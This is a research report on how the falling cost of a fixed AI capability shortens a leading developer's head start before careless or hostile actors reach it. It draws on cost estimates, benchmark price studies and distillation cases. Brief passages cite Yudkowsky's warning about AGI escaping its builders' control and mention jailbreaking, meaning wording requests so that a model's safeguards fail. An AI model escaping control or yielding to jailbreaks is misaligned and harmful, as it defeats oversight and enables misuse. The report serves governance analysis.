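# The falling cost of a fixed AI capability and what a leader's head start is worth

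## The argument in outline and the terms it uses

The first developer to build an AI system with a dangerous capability, such as guiding a novice through an attack on an electricity grid, has that capability to itself for a while before someone careless or hostile has it too. Since 2020, several researchers in AI governance have given reasons to estimate this time from the falling cost of reproducing the capability, rather than from the leader's distance to its nearest competitor. On this view, a capability becomes cheaper to reach once one developer has reached it, so more groups can afford it each year, eventually including one that will misuse it or lose control of it. The leader's time runs out when that group acquires the capability, so a six-month lead over the nearest rival may be a poor guide to how long the leader has to act with care.

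### What it costs to reach a capability

Today's leading AI systems are models with a very large number of parameters, numerical values that determine what output the model produces for a given input. Developers find these values by training, in which software adjusts the parameters step by step until the model's outputs fit the patterns in a huge body of text and other data. Anyone who has the trained parameters can then run the model, which means entering a question or task and computing the output. Training and running a model both use compute, the operations that chips perform, and this report calls the two uses training compute and inference compute. An actor who obtains a model's trained parameters pays only for inference compute.

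A capability level is a fixed standard of what an AI system can do, such as completing a given set of tasks at a given reliability. "As good as the best model of the day" does not qualify because that standard changes over time. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish a model's capabilities, which are the problems it can solve in the world, from its performance, which is a quantitative measure such as its error in predicting the next word. Performance improves continuously as compute grows, while a capability may emerge abruptly, so a developer can pass a dangerous level without having predicted when.

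Their formal model has two steps. A sum of money *i* buys an amount of compute *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*), where *f*ₕ stands for what hardware delivers per dollar. That compute then yields a performance *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*), where *f*ₐ stands for algorithmic efficiency, or how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level, so *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)). Chips and methods both improve, so the same sum buys higher performance each year and the cost of a fixed level of performance falls. That cost is the smallest *i* that an actor must spend at a given date to obtain a system at that level. In its simple form, the model assumes that every actor has enough data and can use only AI models that it trains itself, although an actor who copies someone else's may pay far less.

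GPT-2, an early language model, shows the size of the effect. OpenAI trained it in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week, which cost about $43,000 at $8 per chip per hour. In January 2026 the programmer Andrej Karpathy, in a note that Willison (2026) reproduced, reported beating GPT-2's score on a collection of 22 tests after about three hours of training on a single machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips, at a cost of about $73. He calculated that the cost had fallen 600-fold over seven years, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. In 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*, he had needed a day on a machine of the same type. These costs are hours multiplied by a rental price, and they leave out salaries, experiments and failed runs.

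Over part of the same period, the newest models became much more expensive to train. Pilz and colleagues put the cost of training GPT-3 in 2020 at about $4.6 million and cite a report of up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. This is compatible with the falling cost of a fixed capability because leading developers use efficiency gains and larger budgets to reach new levels of capability, while the GPT-2 level stays as it was in 2019. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner draws a matching distinction between targets for regulation. A rule aimed at the frontier, meaning the most advanced systems of the day, can concentrate on a few very costly projects, while a rule aimed at a fixed capability has to cover a growing number of cheap ones.

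### Who arrives, and when

For any capability level, the leader is the first developer to reach it and the runner-up is the second. One company can therefore lead in finding software flaws and another in biology. Later actors can reach the same level by training their own model, by stealing the leader's parameters, or by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. They can also wait for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, and which its developer cannot take back once they are published.

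Francis (2026) reports in *Palladium* magazine that the Chinese company Moonshot released its model Kimi K3 with open weights a week after the American company Anthropic made its Fable model public again following a US government restriction. Francis writes that K3 performed similarly to Fable on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. The case shows that a restriction on one model may matter only briefly if a comparable one is free to download, although similar benchmark scores do not establish that two models are equally dangerous.

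Two more terms concern the actors who come after the leader. The diffusion frontier is the highest capability level that a wide range of actors can obtain at a given date. An unbound actor is not restrained by any agreement or control and cannot be counted on to be careful. It may be a terrorist group that intends harm or a well-meaning company that runs a system it cannot control.

Suppose a leader reaches a dangerous level in January, the runner-up reaches it in May, the first unbound actor in March of the next year, and a wide set of actors that July. The runner-up margin is then four months and the diffusion margin eighteen. The leader's usable time, from its own arrival to that of the first unbound actor, is fourteen months. The order of these three durations depends on the dates. If the runner-up is itself unbound, usable time shrinks to four months. If a hostile state steals the leader's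 parameters in February, it shrinks to one month, however far behind the runner-up is.

### The premises and what rests on them

With these terms the argument has four premises.

1. The cost of a fixed capability level falls over time.
2. As the cost falls, more actors can reach that level.
3. The harm depends on the level that any one of these actors reaches, whatever its rank among developers.
4. The leader can neither bind all of these actors nor outmatch them.

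Therefore the leader's usable time ends when the first unbound actor reaches the dangerous level, whatever the runner-up does.

The inference also assumes that some of the later arrivals will be unbound. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) argue in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* that a larger group with access is more likely to include someone with malicious aims. To use an invented figure, if each actor independently had a one per cent chance of being unbound, the chance of at least one unbound actor would be about 5 per cent in a group of five and about 63 per cent in a group of a hundred. Real actors are not independent draws, and the poorer ones may differ in character from the richer ones, so the calculation illustrates only the direction of the effect.

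Premise 3 separates this subject from ordinary business competition. In some markets, nearly all customers buy the best product, and a company two years behind the leader earns little. Toner's examples of dangerous capabilities are helping a novice hack the US power grid or engineer smallpox in a garage. A model with either capability is just as useful to an attacker when a better one exists elsewhere. If rank matters, it is because the owner of the better model might use it to stop the attack, and under premise 4 the leader cannot rely on this.

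Binding other actors means keeping them from getting the capability, or from using it recklessly, through treaties, export controls, surveillance or force. Toner illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary history of nuclear weapons in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps falling. At first inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Outmatching other actors means letting them have the capability and cancelling its effects with stronger systems, more copies of them or better preparation. Whether the leader can do this depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how much defenders must spend or achieve to cancel a given effort by attackers.

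Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the danger of losing control of AI, stated the conclusion early and in its starkest form. *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he expected to exceed human ability and which could kill everyone if its builders fail to give it the right aims. He wrote that two years after the leading actor can destroy the world, five others will be able to, and that ever weaker actors will follow with ever smaller shares of the world's computing power. Anyone trying to make AGI safe therefore has a time limit. In his view, the powerful actors can postpone this limit if they all hold back, but they cannot remove it unless progress in both hardware and software halts worldwide. Yudkowsky does not explain how he arrived at the figures of two years and five actors.

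Yudkowsky would be pessimistic even if the runner-up were not reckless. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he says that at least some of the leading people at companies such as DeepMind and Anthropic would probably rather coordinate than destroy the world, and that he worries about the technology spreading beyond them. In the conclusion, "whatever the runner-up does" means that even if an agreement between the two front-runners removes the pressure they put on each other, a third, tenth or hundredth actor will still get the technology.

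The argument concerns plans in which a leader uses its head start for something other than getting further ahead. The leader might slow down and put its staff and computers to work on safety research, so that it can control its next systems. It might prepare defences, such as by finding and repairing software flaws before attackers have a model that can find them, or by helping governments screen orders for synthetic DNA. Or it might try to restrain everyone else. Yudkowsky's version of restraint is a "pivotal act", a single large intervention that uses a powerful AI to prevent anyone from building an uncontrolled one. Milder versions rely on controls over chips and stronger security around model parameters. If the argument is sound, a leader should compare the time its plan needs with its usable time, and a plan that takes much less time than a long lead over the runner-up can still fail.

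### Where the argument came from

The argument grew out of a narrower question about competition between firms. In 2020, Tucker and colleagues asked whether methods that need less data would help small companies catch up with large ones. They distinguished an access effect, in which more actors reach a given level of performance, from a performance effect, in which an actor with given resources reaches a higher level. Pilz and colleagues (2023; AAAI conference version 2025) applied both effects to spending on compute, and called the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible actors the "critical period". In 2025, Toner cited falling costs to argue against proposals to keep dangerous models from bad actors indefinitely. She recommended using the interval before the models spread, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to prepare society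 for them. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, analysed how actors weigh the value of a capability against the cost of acquiring it, and concluded that controls which raise the cost provide a limited window of time.

Not all of these writers accept the whole argument. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, their plain-language summary of the 2023 paper, Heim and Pilz expect only a short window before many groups with fewer resources can reproduce a new capability, which supports premises 1 and 2. They add that the same efficiency gains help the largest investors, who may push the frontier forward faster than others catch up and could use their stronger models to build defences. That is a reason to doubt premise 4, at least in fields where defence is feasible, which they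 say may not include biotechnology.

Toner also limits her claim to misuse by people. She expressly leaves out the danger that AI systems themselves escape control, because societies have long experience of adapting to the misuse of new tools but none of living with machines more capable than they are. Yudkowsky's version concerns this second danger. Both assume falling cost, but a defence that works against a hacker with last year's model may be useless against a system that its own builder cannot control.

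## How fast the cost of a fixed capability falls

The cost of training a model to a fixed capability level is the number of computing operations required multiplied by the price of each. If better methods and data cut the number by a factor of *a* each year and better hardware cuts the price by a factor of *h*, the cost falls by a factor of *a* × *h* each year. Suppose that after one year a developer needs a third of the operations and pays 70 per cent of the old price for each. The training run then costs 0.33 × 0.7, or about 23 per cent, of what it did, a fall by a factor of about 4.3. If both trends hold for a second year, the cost will have fallen by a factor of about 18.

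Better hardware usually reduces the cost less than better methods do. Pilz and colleagues cite research in which the performance per dollar of machine-learning graphics processors (GPUs) doubled about every two years, a factor of 1.4 a year. Lower-precision number formats added a further gain of up to a factor of ten. These trends compare successive generations of chips, and the price of a given machine can also rise. In August 2026, according to the newsletter The Signal (2026), server makers expected the price of systems with Nvidia's newest chips to rise by about 17 per cent. If a developer's methods improved by a factor of 3 in the same year, such a rise would limit the overall fall in cost to a factor of 2.6.

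### Training, tokens and tasks

Each use of a trained model requires inference compute. Developers usually charge for this by the token, a chunk of text a few letters long or the length of a short word. The cost of a task depends on both the price per token and the number of tokens used, and one model may need far more tokens than another to finish the same task.

The difference is largest for agents, which are systems that work through a task in many steps, using tools along the way. *The Harness Effect* (2026) gives the cost of a task that takes *k* steps as

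*C* = Σ (*p*ᵢₙ × *T*ᵢₙ + *p*ₒᵤₜ × *T*ₒᵤₜ), summed over the *k* steps,

where *T*ᵢₙ and *T*ₒᵤₜ are the tokens that the model reads and writes at each step and the *p* terms are their prices. An agent normally rereads the whole record of its work at every step, so the total input grows with the square of the number of steps. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, a 20-step task needs 210,000 input tokens and a 40-step task needs 820,000. Halving the token price would not make up for doubling the number of steps. Discounts for repeated input, which can bring its price down to about a tenth of the list price, soften the effect.

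Costs per task also differ widely between models on sale at the same time. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), which compares agents that work with data, a basic run of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost $8.46 per task at list prices in October 2026, while a run of GLM, a model from a Chinese developer, cost 5.5 cents. The two models may not do the work equally well, so this 150-fold gap does not measure how far the cost of a fixed capability has fallen. Splitting the work among several agents multiplied costs by 1.7 to 4.0, depending on the group of models.

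The relevant cost depends on how an actor gets the capability. Only a group that trains its own model has to pay for both training and use, while a customer pays the developer's price, including profit.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

Researchers use the phrase "algorithmic progress" for two quantities. Progress at the frontier is how much further the leading developers get with a given amount of compute because their methods have improved. To measure it directly, someone would have to train a model with old methods and today's compute, which is too expensive to do at full scale, so researchers usually train small models and extrapolate. Catch-up progress is how quickly the minimum compute needed for a given capability falls after someone first achieves it. Researchers can calculate it from release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute alone.

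Premise 1 is about catch-up, which can be faster than progress at the frontier. A follower knows that the level is within reach, may have read how the leader got there, and can train on the leader's outputs. The first model at a level may also have been wasteful, so a competent second attempt looks like a large gain in efficiency even though the best known methods have barely changed. None of this helps the leader reach the next level.

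The choice of capability level also affects the result. An early study by Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition system from 2012, fell by a factor of 44 over seven years. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, points out that such a result depends heavily on the chosen test and threshold. Old methods can reach an easy threshold with a little more compute, so the new methods seem to add little. But old methods might have needed an enormous amount of compute to reach a hard threshold, in which case almost all of the improvement is attributed to the new methods.

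### Estimates for training

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, compares three common estimates. Epoch AI calculated that the training compute needed for a set performance halves about every eight months. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei guessed at an efficiency gain of about 4 times a year, and researchers at MIT derived a gain of about 3 times a year from the prices of running models. All three imply a halving time of six to eight months. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch's estimate concerns the first stage of training, Amodei's is a guess, and MIT's concerns running existing models.

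Most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, so no single one can track progress for long. To get around this, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,324 scores to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Its statistical model gives each AI model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The expected score is σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent.

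They then related capability to training compute *F*:

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *k* is how much capability rises per unit of log *F*, where *F* is compute, and *b* rises as methods and data improve. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, log *F* can fall by Δ*b*/*k* with no loss of capability, so the compute needed falls by a factor of exp(Δ*b*/*k*). Ho and colleagues estimated *k* from three families of four Llama models each, because models in the same family share methods and differ mainly in compute. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, which implies that the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

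Their range runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. Most of this uncertainty comes from *k*. The first two Llama families imply yearly gains of 5 and 4, while Llama 3.1 implies 20, and Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference. When they tracked the models with the most efficient methods instead of the most capable models, the estimate rose to 9, with a range of 3 to 40. They also excluded distilled models, which makes sense for a study of training methods. But a real follower can use distillation, so 6 may be too low for premise 1.

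*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), measured catch-up directly and found much higher rates. It combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each threshold on the index, it fitted a line through the models that reached the threshold with less training compute than any model before them. The median across thresholds was a 16-fold fall in training compute per year. An average that gave more weight to the thresholds the author trusted was about 60-fold. At those rates, the compute needed for a fixed level of capability halves every two to three months.

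The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B, and the newer model outperformed the older one with roughly a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the training compute needed for a fixed capability would fall by a factor of about 40 a year.

The weaknesses are serious, and the author discusses most of them. The slopes for individual thresholds range from about 2 to about 30,000 times a year. At one threshold, the line starts with Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet follows about a week later with far less estimated compute. A week is too short for the field's methods to have improved tenfold. Leaving out Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model lowered the weighted average to 44 and left the median at 16. The method also selects the lowest compute estimate at each level, so a mistakenly low estimate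 can set the trend. It also scores reasoning models, which generate long chains of intermediate text before they answer, at their highest effort, so part of what their developers saved in training is offset by a higher cost of use.

MIRI's author expected an overall fall of about 20 times in the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200. Ho and colleagues had tried a similar direct method in an appendix and got a median of about 10 and a range of 2 to 400, but they trusted it less than their main estimate. Epoch AI's review of the evidence puts the yearly fall at several times, "possibly even ten times or more", and warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

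The same review suggests that most of the gain may come from better training data rather than new algorithms. A leader can keep a carefully filtered dataset to itself, unlike an algorithm in a published paper, which anyone can copy. A follower without comparable data would have to pay more than the trend implies.

### What it costs to run a model

Prices are easier to observe than training compute. Stanford's AI Index, as reported in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, found that a model at the level of GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and 7 cents in October 2024. The price fell by a factor of more than 280 in about two years, or nearly 17 per year. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the median price of all the models in its data fell from about $30 per million tokens in early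 2023 to under 50 cents in early 2026, or by a factor of roughly 4 per year. Models improved a great deal over that period, so the price of a fixed level of capability must have fallen faster than the median.

Epoch AI tracked the token price of the cheapest model to reach a given score and found that it fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found much lower rates. They multiplied token prices by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark, so the longer outputs of reasoning models raise their measured cost. Their data begin in April 2024, after what may have been an unusually steep early fall, and include nearly ten times as many models per benchmark as Epoch AI's. The table gives the yearly factor by which the cost of a given score fell among the models that offered the best value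 at the time, with 90 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Benchmark | All models | Open-weight models | Open-weight models, hardware gains removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science questions) | 5.3 (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6 (2.2 to 9.6) | 3.2 (1.5 to 6.8) |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7 (1.9 to 11.3) | 3.3 (1.4 to 7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7 (0.7 to 32.2) | too few models | too few models |

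The open-weight column is more useful for an actor who runs a downloaded model. Any company with chips can offer such a model, so competition keeps its price close to the cost of running it, whereas the price of a closed model can also fall because its developer accepts a smaller profit. To isolate the effect of methods and data, Gundlach and colleagues divided by a hardware factor of about 1.4, based on an Epoch AI finding that the cost of a fixed amount of performance drops by 30 per cent a year. The finding's title instead gives a 30 per cent improvement in performance per dollar, which would make the factor 1.3 and raise the last column slightly. For software repairs, the interval includes 1, so those data are compatible with no fall at all.

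The rate of decline also depended on the level of capability. On the science questions, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 31 per year among the highest-scoring models, but by a factor of only 1.7 among the lowest-scoring ones.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds a price index that adjusts for quality, like those statisticians use for computers. It matches 21,024 list prices to a capability scale estimated from 4,605 benchmark scores, then regresses price on capability and month to estimate how the price of a model of constant capability changed. Between January 2025 and July 2026, this price fell by about 40 per cent a year (95 per cent interval: 10 to 59 per cent), a yearly factor of only 1.7.

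Part of the gap between 1.7 and the rates in *The Price of Progress* arises because Zhu's index averages over the whole market, while an actor looking for a given capability can pick the cheapest model that has it. But the lowest prices in his data did not fall much faster than the index. Among models above the median capability of January 2025, the lowest price fell by a factor of about 1.6 a year, and among those above the cutoff for the top quarter, by about 2.3. The rate also depends on the period measured. Half of the index's decline came in February and September 2025, when cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026. A constant yearly rate therefore simplifies a decline that happened in steps.

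Leaked test questions may distort any estimate that relies on benchmark scores. When Zhu checked his capability scale, six of the benchmarks that anchor it showed a pattern consistent with test questions having leaked into training data. Leaving them out hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it lowered the estimated fall in price from 40 to about 29 per cent a year. Some of the small, cheap models that seem to match an older and larger one may do so only because they were trained on more of the questions.

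List prices also don't reflect discounts or changes in what customers choose. Fortune (2026) reported data from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, showing that the average price American businesses paid per million tokens fell 41 per cent from its peak in March 2026, to 68 cents. Frontier models' share of usage dropped from 53 to 45 per cent between early August and September, so some of the fall in price reflects businesses switching to cheaper models.

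The evidence is thinner for completed tasks. In August 2026, Zhu wrote in the abstract of an earlier version of *The Price of Intelligence* that the price per completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models' token use was growing faster than token prices were falling. He now claims only that his data do not establish a fall. All his intervals for tasks include zero, and his token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 that he applied to all earlier months. He also cites Emberson and Roodman, who estimate that the cost of completing tasks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, but notes that his series cover too few of their models to test this.

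The costs in *The Price of Progress* account for the number of tokens used, so they are evidence that answering a hard question at a fixed standard gets cheaper. This evidence does not cover long agent tasks, and much of the information about those comes from companies selling the models. For instance, according to The Signal, OpenAI reported an 82 per cent lower cost per completed task for its GPT-5.6 models on the Terminal-Bench 2.1 test.

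### Whether small actors get the gains

Each of these estimates gives a single efficiency gain for all developers. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, argue that most of the measured gains appear only in very large training runs. If they are right, the falling cost of AI has mainly helped developers who were already rich, and small groups get much less from the same published methods.

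A new method's advantage can be written as a function *f*(*C*), where the new method needs only *C*/*f*(*C*) operations to match what the old method achieves with *C*. If *f* is the same for every *C*, actors of all sizes save in the same proportion, and if *f* grows with *C*, the savings are proportionally larger for bigger runs.

A first set of experiments reversed the improvements in a small transformer, the type of network behind almost all current language models, one at a time to measure how much extra compute it then needed. Most of the improvements saved less than a factor of 2. Together, including the switch from the LSTM, the type of network that transformers replaced, they saved a factor of 7.9, while multiplying the separate gains would predict 21.7. With generous allowances for untested improvements, the total stayed below 100. Ho and others estimated in 2024 that the factor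 for the same period, 2012 to 2023, was 22,000.

They looked for the missing gains in larger runs by training both types of network at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from a factor of 7.9 at an easy threshold to 29 at a harder one. Extending the trend to the compute of a notable 2023 model gives a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data multiplies the gain by 3.7 at that scale, and improvements that work equally well at any scale multiply it by another 2.6. The total is about 3,360, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale. For a run of 10¹⁶ operations, which is tiny by current standards, the gain over a decade might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would have delivered through hardware.

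*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress favoured large training runs and describes an extreme case in which a better algorithm raises capability only if its user has enough compute. Better algorithms could then lower the cost of a given capability level only to a certain point, and a group with too little compute would have to wait for cheaper chips.

The largest network in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the factor of 352 is a long extrapolation. The work covers nothing after 2023, which leaves out reasoning models. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that better settings for the older networks could narrow the gap. When they varied the difference in growth rates by up to a quarter in either direction, the two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the total.

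Even if the finding is correct, it does not necessarily keep a dangerous capability level out of reach of groups much smaller than the leader. Suppose the old method needs 10²² operations to reach that level and the new method needs 1,000 times fewer. Any group that can run 10¹⁹ operations can then reach it. The 20-fold advantage at 10¹⁶ operations applies to much weaker models that are not a concern. Leaders reach new levels with very large runs, so the savings at large scale are the relevant ones.

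Another part of the same study weakens premise 1 more. No one ever trained an LSTM with 10²² operations, so no follower got the full 3,360-fold saving on a capability level that someone had already reached. A follower's saving is relative to what the leader did, and today's leaders already use transformers. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of increasingly large transformers that all use "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network works on each token. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at a constant factor of 2 relative to ordinary transformers. Long-run estimates of frontier progress are therefore a poor guide to catch-up, and comparisons between models that developers built are a better one.

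Those comparisons show slower gains for old and modest levels. The cost of matching GPT-2 fell by about 2.5 times a year. If hardware accounted for a factor of 1.4, that leaves a factor of 1.8 for methods and data. The contrast between 31 and 1.7 in the prices for science questions fits the same pattern. The comparisons cannot show whether a level that is new today will keep its steep rate or slow down as it ages. If the first model at a level is usually wasteful, followers can remove the waste quickly, but after that they depend on better methods.

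### Capabilities that are expensive to use

Cheap training does not help much if each use of the model is expensive. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has argued that reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for successful attempts, improves models mainly by getting them to think for longer. A developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over all its customers, but it pays for the thinking every time the model is used. Ord therefore expects harder problems to stay expensive, according to gu-log's summary in *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026).

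In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. They mention that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Reasoning complicates the estimates for training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites a calculation that the move to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in training compute but made models much more expensive to run. A follower that saves on training this way therefore pays part of the cost later, when it runs the model.

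Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI, who co-wrote the Rosetta Stone paper, answered Ord with data showing that the cost of a given result falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, a task that costs $3,000 when a model can first do it would cost between $30 and $120 two years later, and about $3 after three to four years. As with training, the frontier can become more expensive in the meantime.

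The running cost also matters more for some uses than for others. An attacker who needs one good weapon design can pay $3,000, or even a hundred times that. A company that wants an AI system to do the work of ten thousand engineers must pay to run it at that scale every day. For that kind of capability, high running costs keep poorer actors out for longer than the training cost alone would suggest.

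### From a billion dollars to a million

Suppose a leader first reaches a hypothetical capability level with a training run costing $1 billion. If the cost falls by a factor of *r* each year, it is $1 billion / *r*ᵗ after *t* years, and a follower with budget *B* can afford it when *t* = log($1 billion / *B*) / log *r*. For a budget of $1 million, the cost must fall by a factor of 1,000. The table shows how many years it takes for three kinds of follower to be able to afford this level.

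| Yearly fall in cost | $100 million | $10 million | $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 | 6.6 | 10.0 |
| 3 times | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 10 times | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 20 times | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 |

The factor *r* includes hardware. Multiplying by 1.4 for hardware raises the older estimate of 3 times a year for methods and data to 4.2, the central figure of Ho and colleagues to 8.4, and MIRI's median to about 22. The rows for 3 and 10 are therefore a reasonable range for a new level, with 20 as a fast case based on noisy data. A rate of 2 would better fit an older level like GPT-2's. These rates describe the computing bill for the final training run, and a developer's other expenses may not fall at the same speed.

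The rate may also change over time. Suppose the cost falls by 10 times in the first year, as followers remove the leader's waste, and by 2 times a year after that. A company with $100 million can still afford the capability after one year, as it could if the cost kept falling by 10 times a year, but a group with $1 million has to wait 7.6 years instead of three.

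## How falling cost adds actors

Premise 2 is that more actors will reach a capability level as its cost falls. It is hard to dispute that more of them will be able to afford it, but less clear how many will get it, how they will get it, and how much each will add to the danger.

### Three actors and Capability X

Tucker and colleagues derived the access effect and the performance effect together, in terms of data rather than money. Let *f*(*d*) be the performance a developer gets from an amount of data *d*, and let it rise with *d*. A more efficient method works as if the developer had a larger amount, *g*(*d*). The same data then give higher performance, *f*(*g*(*d*)) > *f*(*d*), which is the performance effect. If *g* is continuous, some smaller amount *d*′ still matches the old performance, *f*(*g*(*d*′)) ≥ *f*(*d*), which is the access effect. A method that improves the leader's performance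 therefore also reduces the data that everyone else who can use it needs to reach the old level.

The form of *g* determines who gains most. If a new method multiplies the value of everyone's data by a constant, all developers gain in the same proportion. If it works like a fixed amount of extra data, as when a developer reuses data from a different task, groups with little data gain proportionally far more than groups with plenty. A free model that anyone can build on resembles such a fixed addition because it is most useful to developers with the least data.

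Pilz and colleagues follow three kinds of actor towards "Capability X", which a model has once its performance passes some threshold. A large investor spends heavily on compute to advance the frontier. A secondary actor, such as a company that builds AI into its products, spends a moderate sum, and an individual or academic group spends very little. None of them can reach the threshold at first. The large investor passes it after one round of efficiency gains, the secondary actor passes it after another, and the individual or academic group eventually does too. By then the two richer actors have reached much higher performance.

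This sequence assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from efficiency gains, and that each actor can use only the models it trains. Pilz and colleagues later drop all three assumptions.

AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly among the largest spenders. A bigger budget lengthens a leader's head start by letting the leader reach a capability sooner, but it doesn't delay anyone else. Suppose Capability X costs $10 billion today and the cost falls tenfold a year. A leader with $1 billion reaches it in one year and a group with $10 million in three, so the leader is two years ahead. If the leader raises its budget to $10 billion, it reaches X today and is three years ahead, but the small group still reaches X in three years.

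Efficiency gains don't reach everyone equally. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4 in 2023. Secret methods still spread through leaks, parallel discovery and staff who change employers. Google, Meta and Amazon also design some of their own chips, so their teams probably get cheaper compute than outside customers do. A follower's costs therefore fall more slowly than the leader's.

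The large investor may also not come first. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ operations to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. Pilz and colleagues warn that such specialised tools could help someone develop a biological weapon. A modest laboratory could build one first, and then no rich leader would have a head start in which to prepare. Even a leader that arrives first may not notice what its model can do until the public has the model, and so lose part of the time it could have used to prepare.

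### Ways around the training bill

The assumption that actors use only what they train is the least realistic of the three. An actor can also buy access to someone else's model, copy the methods behind it, distil it, download it or steal it, and what the actor gains depends on the route.

Buying access is the easiest way to get a capability. A customer who pays for a model through its developer's interface can use it from the first day of sale and needs no chips. The developer keeps the parameters, so it can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. According to *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), anyone who can query a model can try to jailbreak it, which means wording requests so that its safeguards fail. Retraining it to behave differently requires at least an interface that offers fine-tuning, which is further training on the customer's own examples. A dangerous model may therefore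 have a huge number of users from the start, and whether they can use the dangerous capability depends on how well the safeguards work.

An actor that copies methods learns how to build a model but still has to obtain one. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how laboratories with about a tenth of the leaders' compute might keep up. Several Chinese developers are in this position. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

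Other developers have copied some capabilities quickly. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, the 2020 version of the protein model, within seven months, although it knew only the general design. Its model, RoseTTAFold, scored 80.3 per cent on an accuracy measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2, and took about half the compute. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories had their own within months. Epoch AI's researchers estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations and guess, much more speculatively, that o1 took ten times as many.

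A laboratory that copies a new method still has to pay for most of the work. Even if it understood the method on the day of its release, it would need perhaps three months for a training run. MiniMax and Zhipu also use much more compute on experiments than on their final runs. Leaders also copy smaller laboratories by reading their papers and hiring their staff.

In distillation, a follower trains its model on a stronger model's answers to many questions, which transfers skill as well as knowledge. In the original, stricter sense, the follower trains on the probability the stronger model gives to every possible next token, which holds more information than the one token that appears in the answer. An outsider using a commercial interface usually gets only the text.

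Distilling a model doesn't take much text. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models using 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each, or about 4 billion tokens in total. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models, and MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. At 10,000 tokens per exchange, that would be 100 billion tokens, 25 times what DeepSeek used to distill R1.

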